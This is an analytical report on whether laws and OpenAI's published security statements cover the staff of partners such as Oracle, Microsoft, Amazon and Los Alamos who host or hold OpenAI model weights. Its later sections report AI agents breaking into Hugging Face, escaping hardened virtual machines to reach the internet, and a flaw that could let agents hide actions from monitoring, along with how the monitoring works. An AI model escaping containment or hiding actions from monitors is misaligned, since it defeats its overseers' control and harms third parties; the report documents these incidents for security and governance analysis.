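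Under Article 55, these providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for its "physical infrastructure". Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own much of the physical infrastructure for OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore can't meet this duty by securing only its own offices and software, although the Act doesn't define "adequate".

The Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Providers can sign this voluntary document and use it to show that they comply, and OpenAI has signed. Its chapter on safety and security lists insiders among the threats that a provider must guard against, and it contains several measures that bear on hosts:

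- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access
- a register of the devices and locations that store the weights
- encryption of stored weights
- limits on who may physically enter data centers

This chapter clearly requires background checks for OpenAI's own contractors, but it is less clear whether an Oracle employee counts as one. The register and the data center rules apply more easily to a host because they depend on where the weights are, not on who employs the staff.

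Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goals. The security commitment also exempts any model weaker than one whose weights the public can download. By late 2026, the exemption probably covers o3, the model at Los Alamos.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

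The Commission soon used the first of these powers. On 1 September it said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, as reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In some of the requests, it asked developers of the most advanced models about their cybersecurity, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

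The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had recently been in close discussions with them. OpenAI could be among the recipients or the developers left out. The requests are a preliminary step, after which the Commission may open formal investigations.

### When a host or licensee becomes a developer

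Oracle doesn't become a developer by storing a model, and Microsoft doesn't become one by licensing it. Either company could become a developer by doing a great deal of further training on a model.

In California, the developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested a relative test for the EU: a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 6 × 10^26 operations, a figure chosen only for illustration:

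EU threshold: 6 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^26 operations

If Microsoft then trained the model with another 1.5 × 10^26 operations, Microsoft would probably become a frontier developer under California law but not a provider under EU law. Ordinary fine-tuning would fall far below both thresholds.

Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power compared with creating the model, so a holder could remove them without taking on a developer's duties in either place.

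Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models. If one of those models is large enough, its maker has to publish a framework and report incidents involving that model. That wouldn't make either company responsible for reporting a theft of OpenAI's weights, though the same guards and engineers may protect both OpenAI's models and the company's own.

### Sending weights abroad

American export rules apply to whoever sends an item abroad, so they can bind Microsoft or Amazon as well as OpenAI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. Under the rule, companies would need a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for some recipients that met security conditions (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

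The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It left out models with public weights and closed models weaker than the best public ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American models abroad.

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. But the announcement did not repeal the rule, and a year later GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect.

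The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. Any company that had sent a covered OpenAI model to a foreign data center without a licence or an exception therefore faced some legal risk, though probably a small one, since the department had publicly promised not to act.

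Commerce formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026. Its replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chips and the rental of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirm that the category for model weights no longer exists.

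OpenAI and Microsoft therefore no longer need a licence under that category to put a copy of a model in Norway or Abu Dhabi, but exporting the chips to run it may still require a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies.

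A new legal requirement also applies directly to data-center operators, who need a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American operators of foreign data centers are not exempt. The requirement concerns operators' customers and doesn't oblige operators to protect anyone's weights.

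The government can also restrict a model without a category for weights. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone.

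Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and that Fable returned on 1 July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

A similar order about an OpenAI model could affect partner personnel more than any other law. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle might have to check the nationality of every engineer or technician who could access the weights, and stop running the model in foreign regions. The removal of ECCN 4E091 doesn't obviously prevent such an order, because Commerce reportedly based the earlier one on its general export authority and on controls aimed at military-intelligence users.

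### A technician copies an unreleased model

Suppose that in February 2027 an Oracle technician at Abilene copies the decrypted weights of an unreleased OpenAI model onto a drive and takes it home. Oracle discovers the theft on a Monday and tells OpenAI on Wednesday. Nobody has used the copy yet.

Oracle doesn't have to report the theft under the California, New York or EU laws, because it neither trained the model nor sells it as its own. Its unpublished contract may require it to tell OpenAI. As a listed company, Oracle would have to inform the US Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that the theft was material to its own investors, but it might decide that the theft wasn't material.

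OpenAI's duties depend on whether the theft leads to harm:

| Law | Must OpenAI report the theft alone? | If someone uses the copy in an attack that kills a person | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | Yes, if the model has a sufficient connection to New York | New York State, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |
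| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, under the Code | Yes | The Commission's AI Office; five days for a serious security breach |

In California, OpenAI would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York law might not apply to a model that OpenAI developed in California, ran in Texas and never offered to customers.

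Whether OpenAI would have to report an incident in the EU is uncertain too. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also calls on signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights. But if OpenAI intended the model purely for internal use, it could argue that it never placed the model on the EU market and that the reporting duty doesn't apply.

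The technician has probably committed the federal crime of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI could call the FBI, but that law doesn't require it to. If the technician worked for Microsoft instead, the answers would be much the same, because Microsoft's licence doesn't make it the model's developer.

The reporting period under the Code starts when OpenAI becomes aware of the breach. If Oracle waited two weeks to tell OpenAI, as it did with some customers after the 2025 login breach, OpenAI could report the theft 19 days after Oracle discovered it and still be on time.

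## What OpenAI's security statements say about partner personnel

In the Oracle technician example, the law requires little of Oracle, and much depends on a contract that neither company has published. But OpenAI has written publicly about its security more than a dozen times since 2024. Whether a statement applies to the technician depends on whom OpenAI named and which weights it meant. How useful the statement is as evidence depends on whether the control it describes already existed and whether anyone outside OpenAI had checked it.

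### The posts of 2024

OpenAI's earliest and plainest statement about other companies' staff dates from 3 May 2024, when it wrote that weights must be out of reach of unauthorized cloud engineers and data-center technicians. OpenAI didn't limit this to unreleased models, but it put the sentence in a list headed "Key investments for future capabilities" and invited outside researchers to help develop the measures.

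OpenAI also wanted infrastructure providers to be audited against security standards, including new ones written for AI, because developers need assurance that their intellectual property is safe on someone else's machines. The request suggests that OpenAI may not have had enough assurance already. OpenAI accepted that someone has to manage the machines and that "management requires access", so it expected some outside engineers to have access. It didn't explain who would authorize them.

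A month later OpenAI described controls for its research environment on Azure, which mainly concerned unreleased weights. The approval rules appear under a heading that limits them to "Researchers and Developers". OpenAI said the rules were meant to reduce unauthorized internal access and the misuse of employees' accounts.

OpenAI wrote that its protections for weights "may include" the measures it listed, but elsewhere in the post it stated without qualification that access to storage containing weights "requires multi-party approval", so this rule was probably in force for OpenAI's own staff in 2024. OpenAI also allowed exceptions to its controls when research needed them, if other safeguards compensated.

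OpenAI didn't say whether the consultancy that tested this environment had acted as a Microsoft engineer with administrator rights. OpenAI was still "exploring" which compliance standard to use for the environment.

OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In it, OpenAI reported significant investments in safeguards against insider threats to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" but didn't define an insider. The update mentions Los Alamos only as a partner in research on biosciences and other sciences, and doesn't mention the plan to put a model on Venado.

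### The pledge of "direct approval"

OpenAI made its broadest promise in the security paper for OpenAI for Countries, the program of partnerships abroad that it launched in May 2025. It promised continuous oversight of "all personnel" with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and said no "individual or entity" would gain such access without its direct approval. The promise isn't limited to OpenAI's own employees or to unreleased weights. OpenAI wrote that it invests in monitoring and auditing to enforce the rule, but did not name an outside auditor.

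"Access" in the pledge must mean something narrower than the ability to use a model, presumably the ability to reach the weights or the systems that store them. Anyone who opens ChatGPT can use a model, and OpenAI does not approve its users one at a time, so it could not keep the pledge if "access" included ordinary use.

The pledge's geographical scope is also unclear. OpenAI introduced it as part of expanding its "international partnerships", so it may cover a data center in Norway but not one in Texas. However, the sentences about personnel contain no geographical limit, and the same paper describes a security framework for every deployment of a model. Given the paper's purpose, the pledge seems more likely to cover only sites outside the United States.

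It is still worth checking whether OpenAI can apply the pledge to Microsoft and Los Alamos. If it can't do so with organizations it has worked with for years, it will probably have trouble with new partners abroad.

#### Microsoft

Suppose that a new engineer joins a Microsoft team that works with the weights. OpenAI could have approved this person's access in several ways:

- **By name.** Microsoft sends OpenAI the engineer's name and waits for an answer.
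- **By job.** OpenAI agrees that, for example, storage engineers who pass a background check may have access. Microsoft then decides who fills those jobs.
- **By organization.** OpenAI approved Microsoft when it signed the licence, and Microsoft chooses its own staff.

The wording favors the reading that OpenAI approves each person by name. A Microsoft engineer counts as an individual gaining access, and a Microsoft manager's permission is hard to describe as OpenAI's "direct" approval. OpenAI also can't easily oversee all personnel without knowing who they are.

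The available evidence about the partnership suggests that OpenAI approves organizations rather than individual employees. Neither announcement of the licence gives OpenAI a veto over individual employees, and OpenAI's staff can't see who has opened a file in Foundry.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. If 200 Microsoft engineers needed access and a fifth of them changed jobs each year, OpenAI would have to review about 40 new people each year. Microsoft could more reasonably object that the reviews would let OpenAI decide who works on Microsoft's own products.

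OpenAI wrote "individual or entity", so approval of an organization could count as approval of its staff. Under that reading, any company with a licence would satisfy the pledge, which would then add very little to the contract. OpenAI would also still have to provide the continuous oversight it promised in the sentence before the pledge, and for that it would need regular records from Microsoft of who has access. The companies have not announced any such arrangement.

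OpenAI has a partial defense based on timing. Microsoft reportedly had weights by 2023, and OpenAI promised only that nobody "will gain" access without approval. That wording might exempt Microsoft as a company, but it wouldn't clearly exempt an engineer who joined the team in 2026.

#### Los Alamos and Amazon

At Los Alamos, OpenAI could have approved people by name at the start. According to Keating, an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory in person, so OpenAI may well have known everyone who handled the drives that day. The delivery was reportedly in May 2025, the month OpenAI launched the program that includes the pledge.

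Approving new staff as they join would be harder. If the laboratory hired a new administrator for Venado in 2026, OpenAI would need the right to be consulted, or at least told. The government might agree to notify OpenAI's cleared researchers, but it has little reason to let a company veto a cleared employee. Again, the most likely arrangement is that OpenAI approves the laboratory as a whole.

Amazon is a more awkward case for OpenAI because it received its copies of the weights for Bedrock after the pledge, and some of those copies are probably outside the United States. OpenAI can't log in to the accounts that contain them, so unless it has a separate arrangement with AWS, it has approved Amazon as a company and left it to approve its own engineers.

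The pledge applies most clearly to the companies in the original plans for Abu Dhabi and Norway, such as G42 and Nscale. OpenAI could enforce part of the pledge at those sites without the companies' help, because it would decide who logs in to its own software. But it could approve the person who replaces a failed drive only if the building's operator asked first.

### The Preparedness Framework

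OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what the company requires before it develops or deploys a dangerous model. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published.

An appendix lists security practices for High models. OpenAI must prepare for "external and internal" threats and build several layers of defense, including data-center security. It must also limit access to people who need it for their jobs. Outside auditors must regularly check the controls, and OpenAI must publish summaries of the results.

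The appendix requires OpenAI's employees to log in with multifactor authentication from devices that the company manages. It also requires OpenAI to continuously vet and monitor its "third-party suppliers", which should include Oracle because it supplies both hardware and software. But OpenAI put this requirement under the heading "Software Supply Chain Integrity", where the usual concern is a supplier that delivers a compromised product. Vetting Oracle as a company is also different from vetting a technician at Abilene.

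It is hard to tell how firm these practices are. OpenAI wrote that it "will require" them, but the appendix is titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments". The framework's rule on approvals is also weaker than the one from June 2024, when OpenAI wrote that access to weights requires several people's approval. Under the framework, access "may require additional approvals".

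The practices probably didn't apply to o3 when it went to Los Alamos. OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its models were still approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, a month after the reported delivery. The laboratory may have protected o3 much better than the framework required, but the framework isn't evidence that it did.

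Another passage fits Los Alamos better. OpenAI listed "releasing weights" among the kinds of access it could give or deny an actor depending on how much it trusts them. OpenAI therefore regarded giving weights to a trustworthy recipient as compatible with its safety policy. Its examples of how to establish trust, which include existing customer relationships and identity checks, are closer to approving an organization than to approving each of its administrators.

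In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for Critical models, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Version 2 therefore doesn't show what OpenAI now expects of a company that hosts Astra.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

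### The framework for California and the EU

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the document required by SB 53 and the public summary required under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Unlike the May 2024 post, it describes controls that OpenAI says it already has. The company writes that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and restricts access to them, for example through multi-party approval and detailed logs. It says it also screens and trains its "Personnel (employees and contractors)" and watches for unusual activity that might reveal an insider threat.

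OpenAI probably meant individual contractors who work under its own direction. An Oracle technician also works for an OpenAI contractor in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI pays Oracle for a service. But if OpenAI meant to include such workers, it would have to screen and train a large number of people at Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, and perhaps Crusoe's workers at Abilene. It would be odd to announce such a large undertaking in two words.

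One sentence clearly concerns the buildings: "Physical security of hosting infrastructure is protected by access controls and inspections." Oracle controls entry to the Abilene data center, so OpenAI must be relying on Oracle for at least some of this protection. The sentence doesn't specify who carries out the inspections. OpenAI's staff might visit the data center, or Oracle might inspect the site itself and send OpenAI a report.

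The framework's specific protections apply to "unreleased" weights, a term that is ambiguous in the same way in SB 53. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October 2026, contrasts the company's research settings with those in which customers use "our released models". If OpenAI used the word the same way in May, then "unreleased" weights belong to models that customers can't yet use. The specific protections would then leave out the copies behind Foundry and Bedrock and the o3 copy at Los Alamos.

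Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI describes its overall security program as protecting "critical assets, including model weights", with no exception for released models. But it doesn't attach any particular control to that statement.

OpenAI assigns legal responsibility for following the framework to two of its own companies, one for the United States and one for the EU. It doesn't assign any duties to the organizations that host or hold its model weights. It also lists ways it might learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, and contact from regulators or the press. The list doesn't include warnings from data-center operators, although Oracle would probably be the first to discover that a drive had been stolen at Abilene. The list isn't exhaustive, and OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents.

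OpenAI has to assess the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. It could therefore extend the framework to cover hosts' staff without waiting for a new law.

OpenAI publishes reports called system cards when it launches models. In the framework, the company describes them as a place for details of its risk assessments. In its February 2025 update, it listed their contents as safety evaluations, performance limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A card may also describe how OpenAI secures a model's weights, but it is unlikely to contain rules for Oracle's technicians.

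### The security work of 2026

OpenAI wrote much more about security after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of this new work was meant to stop models from escaping rather than to stop people from stealing them.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", which it didn't describe. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements but didn't mention copies held by other organizations. By September, Amazon was offering Astra on Bedrock, apparently from a copy that AWS runs. It isn't clear whether the enhanced protections apply to that copy.

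OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, has more detail on the research environment. OpenAI isolated untrusted programs more strongly, cut more workloads off from the internet and reduced permanent permissions. The document doesn't mention the employees of any host.

Some of these measures would also make theft by a person harder. For example, someone who had stolen an OpenAI researcher's login would have fewer permanent permissions and fewer ways to send out a large file. The measures offer less protection against a host's engineers, because OpenAI was trying to keep a model inside a restricted area of a machine. A cloud engineer who manages the hypervisor is already outside that area, and so is a technician who removes a drive.

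OpenAI's new monitoring system has a similar limit. It examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an Amazon engineer copied a stored weights file, the model wouldn't produce any tokens, so the system would have nothing to examine. OpenAI would need ordinary file-access logs to catch that theft, and on Bedrock those logs belong to AWS.

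By late October OpenAI had built an offline training environment and used AI agents to attack it. The agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI's agents escaped from virtual machines that the company had specially strengthened, so the virtual machines that separate tenants in a cloud may also be vulnerable. These results don't show that the same attack would work on Azure or Amazon's Nitro System.

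OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment, following a model from training to its customers. This division is sensible for safeguards against misbehavior and misuse, but at each stage one model's weights may be in several organizations' buildings.

OpenAI has addressed other organizations' security in one respect, by promising in the 7 August post to give outside testing partners "recommended security controls" for risky evaluations. These partners aren't known to hold the weights. The controls are also only recommended, which would be a weak arrangement for a company that did have a copy.

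### What outside reviewers have checked

OpenAI's best evidence of regular outside checks is the audits it cites in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI reports SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. It also reports certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

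The company being audited largely defines the scope of both kinds of audit. OpenAI doesn't specify in the framework whether the scope includes the research environment or Oracle's halls at Abilene. In June 2024 OpenAI was still looking for a suitable standard for research, so its audits then probably didn't cover weights in the research environment. By May 2026 it described weights as part of the security program that the audits support.

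SOC 2 also has a rule that matters for hosts. A company may leave its suppliers' controls out of the audit and list what it expects the suppliers to do instead. Accountants call this the carve-out method. The company then normally reviews the suppliers' own audit reports. At Abilene, this could happen as follows:

1. OpenAI's auditor tests OpenAI's controls and leaves out Oracle's physical security.
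2. OpenAI obtains Oracle's audit report and checks that it covers the data center.
3. Oracle's auditor tests Oracle's controls and leaves out work that Crusoe does on the building.
4. Oracle obtains whatever assurance Crusoe provides.

Every company in this example could truthfully say it was audited, even if no outside auditor had asked about the background of the person repairing a cooling pipe beside a running server. OpenAI may instead have included its hosts in its own audit, or sent inspectors to Abilene. It isn't clear from the framework which method OpenAI uses.

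The method also fits a host better than a holder. Oracle provides a service to OpenAI, so OpenAI's auditor should at least consider it. Microsoft isn't acting as OpenAI's supplier when it runs its own copy to serve its own customers, so an audit of OpenAI could reasonably ignore that copy, and an audit of Microsoft might concentrate on customers' prompts. The copy at Los Alamos is even less likely to appear in a commercial audit, although the government has its own inspections of classified systems.

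The outside reviews of 2026 were more thorough, but they mostly examined how models behaved. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what its agents had done in its own network and at Hugging Face. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous AI behavior. In October, according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

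OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes. This is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's description of a control as proof that it works. The flaws were in systems OpenAI runs itself, where it can look for mistakes much more easily than at Microsoft or Los Alamos.

Two further projects began in November. For one, OpenAI announced that researchers from the company Cathedral would use its models to attack its defenses. The announcement concerns OpenAI's own systems and platforms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the other, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside OpenAI to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

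OpenAI published rules for those assessors, who are outsiders with unusual access. The rules provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has not published comparable rules for its partners' engineers and technicians who work near its weights.

### Whether the general statements cover partner personnel

OpenAI's general security statements could be read as covering a host's staff unless OpenAI excludes them, with the host's own rules and audits filling any gaps. They could also be read as covering only the people they name.

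The way the controls work is a good argument for the broad reading. If only OpenAI has the key to an encrypted file, an Oracle technician can't read the file, whether or not OpenAI has ever mentioned Oracle. The Preparedness Framework also refers to internal and external threats, which together include everyone.

OpenAI also has reasons not to publish more. In June 2024 it withheld details of how it detects intruders because those details could help an attacker. SB 53's penalties for false statements give OpenAI's lawyers a reason to prefer vague sentences. OpenAI's silence about Oracle's technicians is therefore weak evidence that it has no rules for them.

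OpenAI's wording gives good support to the narrow reading, in which "personnel" excludes hosts' staff. OpenAI defined personnel as employees and contractors, and in 2024 it wrote approval rules for its own researchers and developers. It could also have named hosts' staff, as it did in May 2024 when it called for protection against cloud engineers and data-center technicians as a future measure. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework reports that OpenAI has achieved this protection.

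Hosts' own audits don't fully answer that argument. An auditor may confirm that Oracle locks its server rooms and reviews its employees' permissions, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI approved anyone or that Oracle can't use the key to OpenAI's files.

The broad reading is more convincing for technical controls, because encryption and limits on outgoing traffic protect a copy against anyone who can't get around them. The narrow reading is more convincing for screening, training and approval, which cover only the people an organization actually puts through them. The Frontier Governance Framework is not evidence that OpenAI screens Oracle's technicians, and it doesn't show that those technicians can read the weights.

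OpenAI's own controls may protect the weights hosted at Abilene from Oracle's staff, but its general statements are much weaker evidence about the copies that Microsoft, Amazon and Los Alamos hold and run, even on the broad reading. A Microsoft engineer who opens the weights with Microsoft's permission isn't breaking through OpenAI's defenses.

The table compares each party with OpenAI's main statements. "Possibly" means the wording could cover the party's staff, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it does.

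| Party | OpenAI, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, pledge for partnerships abroad | OpenAI, May 2026 | OpenAI, 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, as an aim | No; Azure is the platform, but the approval rules are for OpenAI's staff | Possibly, as a supplier; unclear for its own copies | Possibly, through approval of the company | Possibly, for building security; staff not named | Not named |
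| Amazon | Yes, as an aim | No | Possibly, as a supplier; unclear for its own copies | Possibly, through approval of the company | Possibly, for building security; staff not named | Not named |
| Oracle and the companies at US Stargate sites | Yes, as an aim | No | Possibly, as suppliers | Possibly, if the pledge applies in the United States | Possibly, for building security; staff not named | Not named |
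| Los Alamos | Unclear; OpenAI was writing about infrastructure providers | No | Probably not for o3, which came before the High threshold | Possibly, through approval of the laboratory | Probably not for o3, a released model | Not named |
| Department of War | Only through its cloud company's staff | No | Only through its cloud company | Possibly, if the department has a copy | Only through its cloud company | Not named |
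| Companies at sites abroad, such as G42 and Nscale | Yes, as an aim | No | Possibly, as suppliers | Yes, though the method of approval is unclear | Possibly, for building security; staff not named | Not named |
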